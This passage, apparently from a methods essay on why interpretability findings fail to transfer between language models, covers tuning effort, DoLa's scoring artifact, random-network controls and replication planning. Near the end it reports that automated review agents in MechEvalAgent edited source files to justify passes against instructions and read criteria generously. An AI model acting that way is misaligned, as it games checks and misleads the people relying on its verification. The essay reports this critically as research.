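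A comparison with equal effort gives this view some support. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tried every layer of Llama-2-7B-chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-chat on validation data and chose layer 13 for the first and layer 21 for the second. Of the 40 datasets they tested, largely the same ones were easy to steer in both models. Unequal tuning can't explain a failure that appears in both models after the same search. But Tan and colleagues used one layer per model for all 40 datasets, because they found that the best layer hardly varied between datasets. Robertson and colleagues found that it varied a great deal between concepts, so some of the hard-to-steer datasets might have been easier to steer at another layer.

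A better search sometimes reverses a negative result. AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, found that features from sparse autoencoders steer models poorly. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) attributes this partly to how the benchmark's creators picked the features. The paper instead picked features by their effect on the model's output. At one layer, these features beat every other method that works on a model's activations, and at another they reached 91% of the best method's score.

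### Older disputes in machine learning

Researchers who train models met the same problem years earlier, when they compared a new method they had tuned carefully with an old one they had not. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson, Islam and colleagues studied programs that learn by trial and error to control simulated robots. For one well-known algorithm, enlarging the network lowered the average score on a running task from 2,201 to −1,180. They also ran another algorithm ten times with identical settings but different random seeds. When they split the runs into two groups of five, the difference between the groups was significant on a standard statistical test. Yet published papers often left out the range of settings tried, and some reported only the best few runs.

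Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed that researchers report performance as a function of the tuning budget. Their formula gives the expected best score after n random tries:

expected best = sum over scores v of v × [P(score ≤ v)^n − P(score < v)^n]

The term in brackets is the probability that the best of the n tries scores exactly v. A team can estimate it from the tries it has already made. Suppose the euro team has tried ten settings in model B. Eight made the model write "euros" in 10% of dollar contracts, one in 40% and one in 60%. The expected best is 18% after one try, 38% after five and 50% after ten. The formula assumes that the team draws its settings independently and at random, so it doesn't apply when a researcher adjusts the settings by hand after each result.

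Dodge and colleagues showed that the number of settings tried can determine which method scores better. In judging the sentiment of film reviews, a simple program did better on average than a neural network with fewer than 10 tries, but the neural network did better with more. They also estimated that matching the published score of a well-known question-answering model would take 55 random tries, or 18 days on one graphics processor. The original paper had not reported how the model's settings were chosen.

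Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) later proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that the estimate is biased and tends to come out too low, and they offered an unbiased version. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021) replied in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* that biased estimates led to fewer wrong conclusions about which model was better, probably because they vary less. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (2023) added confidence bands, which show whether a team has made enough tries to support its conclusion.

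Practice has changed more slowly. In a sample of 50 papers from a 2018 conference on language processing, Dodge and colleagues found that 74% reported at least some of the best settings but only 10% reported the number of tries. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) found that fair tuning was still the exception in research on optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model's weights during training. Developers had claimed that their new optimizers trained models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as the standard one, AdamW. But tuning a single setting in a widely copied recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast. When Wen and colleagues tuned every optimizer carefully, the best new ones were at most 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and only 1.1 times as fast in the largest models tested.

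*Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers, points out that the opposite bias is also possible, because a new optimizer may look bad if researchers run it with settings chosen for AdamW.

Interpretability researchers could publish Dodge and colleagues' curve, which plots the expected best result against the number of settings tried, for both the original and the target model. Suppose the first team's curve shows an expected best of only 15% after 20 tries and 60% after 200. A second team that gets 12% after 20 tries in the target model has roughly the result it should expect if the models are alike, and it would need to try as many settings as the first team did before claiming a difference. If it still finds nothing after searching more widely than the first team, lack of effort is no longer a good explanation. The second team can make this argument only if the first has published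 how many settings it tried.

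## When the original finding was an artifact

A finding may fail to transfer because it was never true of the original model. What happens to such an artifact in a second model depends on whether it came from chance or from a bias in the method.

A fluke is a result that arose by chance. In the euro example, the first team might have tested only ten contracts, or kept whichever of its 200 settings happened to give the strongest result. The effect disappears in model B because the same chance result does not recur there.

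A biased method, such as the scoring bug described earlier, produces the result regardless of what happens inside the model. If the code counts every answer except "dollars" as "euros", any vector that stops a model writing "dollars" will look like a euro direction, in model B as well as model A. In experiments that inject a concept and ask the model whether it notices anything, a general shift towards answering "yes" can likewise be mistaken for noticing the injection.

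The earlier worked example gave an artifact a probability of 0.15. Suppose that this consists of 0.08 for a fluke and 0.07 for a method bias. A fluke gives a positive result in the target model 5% of the time, and a bias does so 80% of the time if the second team reuses the pipeline. One test then changes the probabilities as follows:

| Explanation | Before the test | After a null | After a positive result |
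|---|---|---|---|
| Effect present in the target model | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.85 |
| Real difference between the models | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| Original finding a fluke | 0.08 | 0.15 | less than 0.01 |
| Original finding due to a method bias | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.12 |

A failed transfer nearly doubles the probability that the original finding was a fluke but more than halves the probability that it came from a bias. A successful transfer almost rules out a fluke but makes a bias more likely. Success in other models is therefore a good argument against a fluke but a poor one against a bias.

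### How DoLa chooses a word

One well-documented case involves both a method bias and a real difference between models. In *DoLa*, Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023) tried to make language models state fewer falsehoods without retraining them. They started from the idea that transformers bring in factual knowledge mainly in their later layers. In their example, which concerns the capital of Washington State, the probability of the tempting wrong answer, "Seattle", stays about the same from layer to layer, while that of the right answer, "Olympia", rises towards the end.

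DoLa favours words whose probability has risen. For each word the model writes, it works like this:

1. Use the logit lens to get next-word probabilities from a set of earlier layers.
2. Pick the earlier layer whose probabilities differ most from those of the final layer.
3. Give each word the score log(final probability ÷ earlier probability), and exclude words whose final probability is below a fraction α of the top word's.
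4. Apply a softmax, a function that turns the scores into probabilities adding up to 1.

Suppose "Seattle" goes from 0.40 to 0.45 between the two layers and "Olympia" from 0.05 to 0.40. The model would normally write "Seattle". Under DoLa, "Seattle" scores about 0.1 and "Olympia" about 2.1, so the model writes "Olympia".

Chuang and colleagues tested DoLa on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In the multiple-choice version, researchers calculate the probability the model assigns to each listed answer. MC1 is the share of questions on which the best true answer gets the highest probability, and MC2 is the average share of the probability that goes to true answers. Chuang and colleagues reported that DoLa raised MC2 from 0.41 to 0.64 for the original Llama 7B.

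They left out the softmax only for this test. In an appendix, they explained that the scores were higher without it and gave the score with it, 0.52. They pointed out that both scores are well above 0.41, but the main results include only the higher one.

### A scoring rule that rewards long answers

To score an answer of several words, researchers add up the logarithms of the words' probabilities. The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so an extra word can never raise the total. DoLa's raw scores are not logarithms of probabilities, and Da Silva and colleagues, who retested the method on ten models, found that they were all positive, so every extra word raised the total. On some TruthfulQA questions the true answer is also the longest, so the model got credit for the answer's length.

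The softmax removes this advantage because it subtracts the same amount from the score of every word that could come next:

log probability = score − log(sum of e^score over all words)

Suppose a true answer has 12 words that score 1 each and a false answer has 5 words that score 1.5 each. Without a softmax, the true answer scores higher, 12 to 7.5. If a softmax subtracts 3 from each word's score, the totals become −24 and −7.5, and the false answer scores higher.

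Da Silva and colleagues confirmed the problem by removing the comparison between layers altogether. They took each model's ordinary final scores, shifted them so that all were positive, added 20 to each and left out the softmax. This crude bonus for length raised MC2 in all ten models:

| Model | Plain model | DoLa without softmax | DoLa with softmax | Plain model with length bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
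| Llama 7B | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.68 |

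A team that copied the original scoring would have reported gains in eight of the ten models and concluded that DoLa transfers well. With the softmax, only Llama 7B and Pythia gained much. Most of the others hardly changed, and Qwen 2 72B got much worse. (Da Silva and colleagues give the plain Qwen 2 7B a score of 0.58 in another table, so DoLa may have harmed that model too.)

The bias did not carry over to every model. Without the softmax, DoLa still scored below the plain Llama 2 70B and Qwen 2 72B models. A failed transfer is therefore only moderate evidence against a method bias.

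Selection also contributed to the original result, because the team compared two scoring rules and kept the one that scored higher. But if the higher score had been pure luck, the rule would not have helped in other models.

### What was left of the claim

After the correction, about half of the reported MC2 gain in Llama 7B remains when α is 0, which excludes no words; Da Silva and colleagues got an MC2 of 0.52. With α at 0.1, the value given in the original paper, they got only 0.44, and MC1 did not improve.

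Other tests also suggest a real effect in Llama 7B. On FACTOR, a benchmark in which the model picks the accurate continuation of a text, DoLa raised Llama 7B's accuracy on news stories from 58% to 63%. Pythia's accuracy fell from 51% to 48%, and no other model changed by more than about a point.

Chuang and colleagues also tested answers that the models wrote themselves. The length bias cannot explain those results, because a softmax never changes which word has the highest score. A combined score for truthful and informative answers rose from 27 to 41 in Llama 7B and from 27 to 46 in MPT-7B, a model from another family. Da Silva and colleagues could not repeat this test because its judge was a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI no longer offers.

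The original team had one failed transfer of its own, in GPT-2 Medium, where DoLa cut accuracy on the FACTOR news stories from 41% to 22%. Chuang and colleagues suggested that small models know too few facts for their layers to differ in a useful way. That may be right for GPT-2 Medium, but it can't explain why models with 70 billion parameters gained nothing.

### The search for a cause

Da Silva and colleagues first tracked the probabilities of true and false answers across layers. Both stayed low for many layers and then began to rise at the same layer. If true and false answers rise together, comparing the final layer with an early one gives little information about which is true. This could explain the failures, but not why Llama 7B and Pythia should be exceptions.

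Da Silva and colleagues then tested whether the late, joint rise came from the second stage of pretraining that many developers now add, which uses better text and smaller adjustments to the weights. They examined OLMo, whose developers publish its weights from many points in training. The pattern was much the same at the end of both stages and had already appeared after 100 billion tokens, so the second stage is an unlikely cause in OLMo, though it could still be the cause in other models.

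Architecture did not explain the failures either, although Gemma 2 9B behaves differently from the other models. Even in its early layers, the logit lens gives the top word a probability of nearly 1. This may be because Google trained the model partly to imitate a larger one.

The amount of training text could still explain why only Pythia and Llama 7B gained. Pythia was trained on 300 billion tokens and Llama 7B on 1 trillion, while the other tested models with published figures were trained on at least 2 trillion. The early appearance of the joint rise in OLMo counts against this explanation, but that check measured probabilities in the layers, not DoLa's scores. Running DoLa on early and late versions of OLMo would test the explanation more directly.

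Later work has also found problems with DoLa in its original form. *PruneCD* (2025) reports that DoLa often picks the earliest layer available, whose predictions are too uninformative for a useful contrast. PruneCD instead compares the full model with a copy that skips eight middle layers. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tested 24 configurations of layer contrast on 200 questions that models had confidently got wrong and 200 they had confidently got right. Among configurations that kept at least 97% of the right answers, the best corrected only two to four more answers than it made wrong. In one Qwen model, a stronger contrast kept only 1% of the right answers. A lack of tuning is therefore unlikely to explain the failures in newer models.

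The DoLa finding combined a scoring artifact with a real effect that seems to hold in only a few models, so calling the whole finding "real" or "not real" would have overlooked one or the other.

### The dead salmon

Researchers can check a method for bias by applying it to something that cannot have the effect. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from an example of this. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found places in its brain where activity seemed to track the task.

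The analysis tested many small volumes of the brain, called voxels, without correcting for the number of tests. If a scan has 50,000 voxels and each has a 0.1% chance of a false positive, about 50 will look active by chance. The simplest correction divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. Keeping the chance of any false positive below 5% would then require a threshold of one in a million for each voxel.

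A second dead salmon would probably have produced active voxels too, but in different places. The claim that some part of a salmon's brain responds to emotions would then have transferred, even though the claim about a particular spot would not. How precisely a team states its finding can therefore affect whether an artifact fails to transfer, as a fluke would, or recurs, as a bias would.

### Probes on random networks

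Interpretability researchers can test an analysis by running it on a network with random weights. The network has learned nothing, so an analysis that finds a learned mechanism in it must be wrong. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a test in which a probe on a randomly initialised BERT, an early Google language model, could tell positive from negative film reviews better than chance.

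A sentiment probe can work even on an untrained network. A random network still gives the word "terrible" the same starting vector each time it appears, and random layers scramble that vector without erasing the information in it. The probe can therefore detect which words were in the input, even though the network has computed nothing about sentiment.

The paper proposes comparing a trained network with many random ones:

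p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) ÷ (number of random networks + 1)

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.01. In the film-review test, probes on every layer of the trained BERT clearly beat guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on random networks. In the part-of-speech test, only probes on the middle layers were distinguishable. The other layers may still contain the information, but the probe results give no evidence that training put it there.

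A third test concerned an earlier finding that language models represent geography. A probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160m's activations. It explained about 45% of the variation before the first layer, and 38% after the vectors had passed through random layers. The probe did somewhat better with trained layers than with random ones, and by the end of the network the difference was far too large to be chance. Training therefore improved the predictions, but by much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

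A probe for sentiment would therefore seem to transfer from BERT to almost any other model, including one that nobody had trained.

### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Sparse autoencoders raise the same concern. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of the same models. They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A large language model described each feature from texts that activated it, then used the description to judge whether marked words in other examples activated the feature.

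The trained and randomised models got similar scores. As a control, Heap and colleagues fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each word's vector, so no word had a consistent representation. The control scored far lower than the others. The descriptions therefore depended on consistent input, but apparently not on anything the network had learned.

Features in the randomised models mostly responded to one word or a few words. For example, one feature in layer 24 of a randomised Pythia-6.9B was active on "tasks". In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, and some of these still matched their descriptions well. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score is not evidence of complex, learned features, but they do not claim that autoencoders learn nothing from training. A bad autoencoder can also score about as well as a better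 one. In Pythia-1B, a very small autoencoder reconstructed the activations much worse than the standard version but got a similar score.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and made part of the autoencoder random instead. In one version they fixed the features' directions at random values, in another they let the directions move only a limited distance from a random start, and in a third they fixed what activates each feature. They compared these with fully trained autoencoders, mainly on Gemma-2-2B:

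| Measure | With random parts | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in the activations explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Match between features and descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing specific facts | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Some of these random parts could still change during training. In the version with limited movement, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, which allows up to 36% of its squared length to come from training. That is a lot in a space with more than 2,000 dimensions, so good scores for that version may partly reflect real learning.

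A test on artificial data avoids this problem because the true features are known. Korznikov and colleagues built activations from 3,200 features, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. Three of the four autoencoder designs they tested explained 71% of the variation but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while one of the others recovered 3 of the 3,200. Real activations may not be built this way, but the test shows that an autoencoder can reconstruct its input well with mostly the wrong features.

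Heap and colleagues used TopK autoencoders, so the similar scores for trained and random networks are not limited to weaker autoencoder designs. A report that "most features in model B are interpretable too" is therefore weak evidence that a finding about model A transfers. The evidence would be stronger if the features did something that features from a random network cannot do.

### Four ways for an explanation to fail

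*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four failure modes. In the euro example, each would tend to produce a different result in model B:

| Failure mode | Example in model A | Likely result in model B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error: the result depends on the sample, the seed or an uncorrected search | Ten contracts happen to go the right way | The effect disappears |
| Misspecification: even the best explanation of the chosen kind fits badly | The team looks for one euro direction, but the model uses several | A weak effect, which varies with the contracts |
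| Non-identifiability: incompatible explanations fit equally well | Either of two heads could pass as "the" currency head | The second team names another head |
| Mismatch between measure and claim: the team measures one thing and reports another | A probe detects euro contracts, and the team says the model uses this information | The probe works again |

The dead salmon result was an estimation error. DoLa's length bias was a mismatch between the metric and the claim, because MC2 partly measured the length of answers while the claim was about their truth. More data or a stricter threshold helps with estimation error but would not have corrected DoLa's scores.

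### How two sound studies can disagree

The paper treats non-identifiability as the deepest of the four problems, because it can remain even if a team has unlimited data and makes no mistakes. Its worked example translates easily into the euro case. Suppose heads P and Q both recognise euro contracts, and the model writes "euros" if at least one of them signals "euro". A team can test three explanations of this behaviour:

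| Explanation | Keep only the named heads | Force P to signal "euro" in a dollar contract | Force Q to signal "euro" in a dollar contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only P matters | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Only Q matters | Right | Wrong | Right |
| P and Q both matter | Right | Right | Right |

All three explanations pass the usual test of a circuit, which is in the second column. Forcing a head to signal distinguishes them. If the team forces Q to signal "euro", the model writes "euros", but the explanation that only P matters predicts "dollars".

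Suppose one team reports head P in model A, and another team studies an exact copy of A and reports head Q. The second team would announce a failed transfer, even though the models are identical and both circuits passed the standard test. Neither head is an artifact, since each can perform the task, but it is a mistake to describe either as the only head that can.

Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because P alone and Q alone are equally simple. More kinds of intervention can only narrow the choice, but in a large network nobody knows in advance which parts duplicate each other, or on which inputs. The paper cites exhaustive studies of toy networks that found many incompatible explanations for the same behaviour, even when the network was random. Redundancy may also help explain why Makou and colleagues found circuits that overlapped so little when they ran the same search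 twice on one model.

Some researchers reply that a network implements one particular algorithm, regardless of what our tests can detect. The paper accepts that this may be true, but points out that a researcher still needs evidence that singles out that algorithm. In the example, the correct answer is that both heads matter, but a team that only switches heads off could keep missing this no matter how many contracts it tried.

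## Tests that separate the explanations

A null result in the target model means little unless the test would have found the effect if it were there. But if the only way to show that the test works is to find the effect with it, the reasoning is circular, because the existence of the effect is what is in dispute. The sociologist Harry Collins named this problem the experimenters' regress. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998), he sees no formal way out of it. He thinks scientists end such disputes by negotiation, and that their careers and social interests influence the outcome.

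### Calibration on known effects

Collins's strongest example is the search for gravitational waves, the ripples in space that general relativity predicts. The physicist Joseph Weber reported detecting them, but six other experiments found none. Collins denies that the six were proper replications. Weber's detector was also a new type, built to detect something nobody had observed before, so there was no standard way to check it.

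The physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin replies that experimenters can calibrate an instrument on effects they already know. A new spectrometer should show the Balmer series, a set of lines in the light from hydrogen. If it does, physicists have a reason to trust what it shows for an unknown substance. Weber's critics similarly tested their detectors with sound pulses of known energy and could detect them. Weber could not detect such pulses, and neither could the critics when they used his method of analysis. They also applied his method to their own data and still saw no gravity waves. Weber had also reported coincident signals from two detectors when the data had been recorded four hours apart.

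Collins argues, though, that success with a stand-in such as a sound pulse gives no independent reason to trust the detector, because the stand-in differs from a gravity wave. Franklin answers, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, that the gravity-wave case is not typical. He says the stand-in is clearly adequate in most experiments, and that when this is in doubt, the experimenters have to show that it is adequate.

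Calibration can go wrong if the two sides disagree about the known effect. Boyd's *Epistemology of Experimental Physics* describes a 1660s dispute between Christiaan Huygens and Robert Boyle, who had each built an air pump. Huygens purged a tube of water of dissolved air, then pumped out the air around it, and the water stayed up in the tube. He took this as the sign of a good pump, but Boyle suspected that the pump had left too much air behind. A physicist who recently repeated the experiments concluded that the old pumps probably left more than 15% of normal air pressure, enough to hold up about 1.5 metres of water, so a better pump would have removed the effect Huygens used for calibration.

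### How far this works inside a language model

Some parts of an interpretability experiment are easier to calibrate than a gravity-wave detector. After adding a euro direction to model B, a team can read the activations to confirm that they changed by the intended amount at the intended token. The team can also check the scoring code against hand-labelled answers.

Finding a known effect inside the model is harder. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) notes that researchers rarely know the true mechanism of a model trained on natural data, and that finding it is arguably the purpose of their methods. One solution is to build models whose mechanism is known. Sharkey and colleagues describe doing this by translating a simple program directly into a network's weights, or by training a network so that it has to use a chosen mechanism.

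A method can pass one such test and fail another. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* planted words that gave away the right label and checked whether methods that rank a text's words by importance could find them. A method that searches for the best score on standard quality measures did well with some kinds of planted word and failed with others. A simple gradient-based method found most kinds reasonably well, although it came last on most of the quality measures. So a team that calibrates its method on small artificial models can't assume it will work equally well in a large one.

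Collins's objection also has more force here than in most of physics. Refusal directions are an obvious stand-in for a euro direction, because researchers have already used them to steer many models. But refusal may be a much stronger effect, so a pipeline too crude to find a euro direction could still find a refusal direction. A better stand-in would have an effect about as weak as the one expected from the euro direction, and would act on the same kind of output. One example is a direction that makes the model write "kilometres" instead of "miles". Even then, the two effects may be best induced at different layers.

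### Six tests

No single check can tell the explanations apart, but each explanation predicts a different pattern of results across several checks. For each explanation, the table gives the expected answer to each question if that explanation alone is true. It lists flukes and biased methods, the two kinds of artifact, separately because they behave very differently.

| Test | Models differ | Method not carried over | Too little search | Fluke | Biased method |
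|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original code on the original model, fresh data: does the effect appear? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| New pipeline on the original model: does the effect appear? | Yes | No, if the fault affects both models | Yes | No | No, unless it shares the bias |
| Positive control on the target model: does the known effect appear? | Yes | No, if the fault affects the control | Yes | Yes | Yes |
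| Retuning on the target model: does the effect appear? | No | Only if the fault was in a setting | Yes | No | No, unless it shares the bias |
| Negative controls with the original pipeline: does an effect appear? | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Changing the suspected moderator: does the effect change with it? | Yes | No | No | No | No |

Running the original code on fresh data, with the settings fixed beforehand, usually takes fewer resources than the other tests. It can detect flukes but not bugs in the code, and it gives no information about model B.

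If the second team's own pipeline finds the effect in model A, the original finding is unlikely to be an artifact and the pipeline can detect the effect, though the layer and strength may still be wrong for model B. A failure to find it in A is harder to interpret, because either the original result or the new pipeline could be wrong. The team can then replace one part of its pipeline at a time with the original, for example by scoring its own outputs with the original code, as Weber's critics did when they applied his analysis to their data.

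A positive control on the target model, B, can expose problems that occur only there. If a kilometre direction known to work in B has no effect, the team should suspect its code before drawing any conclusion about euros. If it does work, gross errors are unlikely, but the settings might suit the kilometre direction and not the euro direction.

To test whether it searched too little, the second team can search again in model B with as many tries as the first team used in model A, then score the best setting on contracts not used in the search. The same number of tries may still be too few, because the settings that work may be rarer in B. If the search finds nothing, that result is as consistent with the finding in A being an artifact as it is with a difference between the models.

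Negative controls apply the method where the effect should be absent. Besides random networks, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests several easier versions. A team can shuffle the labels to see whether its probe finds a pattern even in meaningless ones. It can randomly rotate the residual stream at the layer under study, or randomize the weights of a single block, to see whether the result depends on what the model learned there. It can also test partly trained checkpoints to see whether the effect was present before the model could do the task. Most of these controls need no retraining, and 20 random versions are enough for a p-value below 0.05.

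The control has to match the suspected bias. A random network produces nonsense, so it would never reveal the general shift towards answering "yes" that steering can cause. To detect that shift, the team would have to ask the trained model irrelevant questions whose right answer is "no". Controls that show no bias rule out only the biases they could have revealed, and they do little to rule out flukes.

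The last test changes the suspected difference between the models, as in the earlier comparison of base and instruction-tuned versions. If no suitable checkpoints exist, the team can fine-tune a copy. But fine-tuning alters many things at once and may change which layer or strength works best, so the team has to retune both for each version. A null result counts against only the proposed moderator that was tested.

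### What the tests do to the odds

In the earlier worked example, an artifact was 0.6 times as likely as a real difference between the models, and null results in model B could not change this. Now suppose that the second team tries its pipeline on model A. If the effect is real there, a sound pipeline finds it 90% of the time; if the finding was an artifact, the pipeline reports it only 10% of the time. A positive result is then nine times as likely with a real effect, and the odds fall:

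0.6 × (0.1 ÷ 0.9) ≈ 0.07

If the pipeline finds nothing in A, the odds rise instead to 0.6 × (0.9 ÷ 0.1), or 5.4.

These figures assume that the pipeline is independent of the original. Suppose the second team reuses the scoring code and therefore repeats a fluke 5% of the time but a bias 80% of the time. With the earlier probabilities of 0.08 for a fluke and 0.07 for a bias, an artifact then gives a positive result 40% of the time, and the same success in model A lowers the odds only to about 0.27.

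With independent code, the team has nearly ruled out an artifact, but model B may still have the effect. So it retunes on B and again finds nothing. Assume that this search would miss a real effect 10% of the time if the first settings were adequate and 20% of the time if they were not, and that it finds nothing 95% of the time if B has no effect. The probabilities, rounded, change as follows:

| Explanation | After the first null in B | After success in A | After retuning in B finds nothing |
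|---|---|---|---|
| Effect present in B, method adequate | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Effect present in B, method or settings inadequate | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Real difference between the models | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Original finding an artifact | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The success in A makes an artifact unlikely, and the null result in B, after a longer search, makes it unlikely that B has the effect.

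### When only the developer can run the test

If model A is closed, only its developer can run the original code or a new pipeline on it. Outsiders can run any test on model B, but positive controls and longer searches there don't change the relative odds of an artifact and a real difference.

If the developer has published its code, outside researchers can run it on a random network or with irrelevant questions and look for a bias. They can also test the developer's explanation by changing the supposed moderator in an open model. Neither check can show that the effect exists in A.

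The developer could settle much of the dispute by running the outsiders' pipeline on its own model and publishing the result, including the individual outputs. Letting outsiders run it would be better still, because a developer has a reason to stop looking for errors once the result is favourable. If a developer attributes the failure to differences between the models but refuses to do either, outsiders have no reason to consider an artifact less likely.

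### Planning the tests as a series

Uygun-Tunc argues that a replication should target one named assumption. In an earlier paper, *A Falsificationist Treatment of Auxiliary Hypotheses in Social and Behavioral Sciences*, Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2020) proposed a way to organise several replications, the Systematic Replications Framework. In their example, researchers testing whether intelligence predicts social class have to assume that a school test measures intelligence and that occupation reflects class.

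The framework has three steps:

1. Repeat the original study as closely as possible.
2. Keep the measure of the outcome fixed and vary how the study measures or produces the supposed cause.
3. Return to the original version of the cause and vary the measure of the outcome.

The euro team would first repeat its experiment on model A. It would then build the euro direction in several ways while keeping the scoring the same, and then try different scoring rules with the original direction. If every direction works under one scoring rule and none works under the others, the scoring is the likely problem. The second team could run the same tests on model B. Researchers retesting DoLa similarly kept the method fixed and changed only whether the scores went through a softmax.

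The framework's designers object to proposals to choose measures at random and average over them. They argue that nobody can list all possible measures to sample from, and that errors from bad measures may not cancel out. They accept random sampling for exploration, but for tests they want researchers to vary the assumption behind the most plausible rival explanation.

Changing one thing at a time can fail in interpretability because settings often depend on each other. For example, a later layer may need a stronger injection, so changing only the layer would show no effect, while changing only the strength would produce gibberish. Researchers have to vary layer and strength together and treat them as one assumption.

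Uygun Tunç and Tunç also recommend registering the whole series in advance, which makes it harder to run many versions and publish only the successful ones. They think this would be particularly useful in adversarial collaborations, in which researchers who disagree design a test together. Such collaborations are rare, and most have involved a single test, so the parties could still argue about what a mixed result meant. With a planned series, they can disagree about the best measure as long as they agree on what they will conclude from each pattern of results. A defender of the euro direction might accept beforehand that, if a kilometre direction works in model B but none of 200 settings for the euro direction does, B has no euro direction of the kind found in A.

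### Saying in advance where a finding should hold

The original team can prevent some of these disputes by stating where it expects its finding to hold. For the euro direction, the team might predict that injection will work in any model that fills in the right currency at least 90% of the time, if the direction is added in the middle third of the layers at 10% to 30% of the length of the residual stream. It could add that it makes no prediction for models trained mainly on languages other than English.

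A failure would count against the finding only if it occurred in a model that meets these conditions, not in one the team had excluded. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also calls for researchers to state whether their claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic, and which alternatives remain open. A second team would then know whether to look for the same head or only for the same effect on the output.

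Uygun-Tunc points out that a finding is far weaker evidence if it holds only under narrow conditions. This is a drawback of limiting a claim so narrowly that no other model could contradict it, as authors may be tempted to do. A team that has studied one model has little basis for predicting what happens in others, so its first statement of where the finding holds will be partly a guess. Even a wrong guess is useful if it specifies a model in which someone can test it.

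### Automated re-execution

Repeating a study takes time that reviewers rarely have. MechEvalAgent, a system Bai and colleagues built to check interpretability projects, uses AI agents to do part of this work. One agent tries to reproduce the results from the research plan and the code, without seeing the final report, so that it can't copy the conclusions. A separate agent then compares the reproduced results with the originals. Other agents check whether the claims match the evidence.

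Three of the paper's authors assessed the same 30 projects by hand and found 87 failures. The agents found 67 of these and another 51 that the human reviewers had missed. Agreement with the human reviewers was above 80% for the full system, which could run the code, and about 45% for versions that could only read. The human reviewers took 2.2 hours per project on average, while the agents usually needed under 30 minutes for projects by AI researchers and about an hour for projects by human researchers.

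The failures were of several types, and some could easily mislead a team that wants to test a finding elsewhere:

| Type of failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Code that does not run | A published notebook was not a valid file |
| Missing code | A published project lacked the scripts for its probes and robustness tests |
| Undisclosed selection | An AI researcher calculated a correlation on the first 20 examples only and got 0.66; the full data gave 0.72 |
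| Unexplained change of model | The code switched to GPT-2 Medium after another model failed to load |
| Conclusion at odds with the result | A report called a hypothesis strongly supported, although the circuit on its own slightly favoured the wrong answer |
| No measure of uncertainty | 80% of projects lacked adequate error bars or statistical tests |

The change of model matters especially for transfer, because a second team that did not read the code closely could compare its target with the wrong original model. The human reviewers noticed the switch and criticised it as unjustified, but the loading error that caused it was visible only in the code.

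The system is much weaker as a test of transfer. An agent gets up to three attempts to find a suitable new model or dataset, and a finding passes if it holds there in at least one example. Some checks tested only whether early layers did roughly the same job in another model, which the human reviewers considered too little. The agents also did not search for settings as thoroughly as a fair comparison would require. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that a pass does not guarantee transfer.

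The agents were also biased towards approval. In early runs they sometimes edited the source files to justify a pass, despite instructions not to, and they tended to read unclear criteria generously. Stricter instructions and file restrictions largely stopped the editing. The human reviewers found 20 failures that the agents missed, including a score reported as an average over a whole set of tasks that came from translation alone. For now such agents are most useful for rerunning the original code and finding out why it breaks. A second team should do this before spending weeks on another model.

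## A worked case: whether language models detect concepts injected into their activations

All four explanations come up in a dispute about whether language models can tell when researchers have altered their activations. They add a steering vector for a concept such as "bread" to the model's residual stream and ask the model whether it notices anything. Anthropic reported in 2025 that some of its Claude models sometimes answer yes and then name the concept. Outside researchers can't access Claude's activations, so they have tried the experiment on open-weight models. One researcher found no successes in 400 trials, while other teams found the effect in several models. In these studies, a model "detects" an injection if it answers yes more often when a concept has been injected than when none has.

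### Anthropic's experiment

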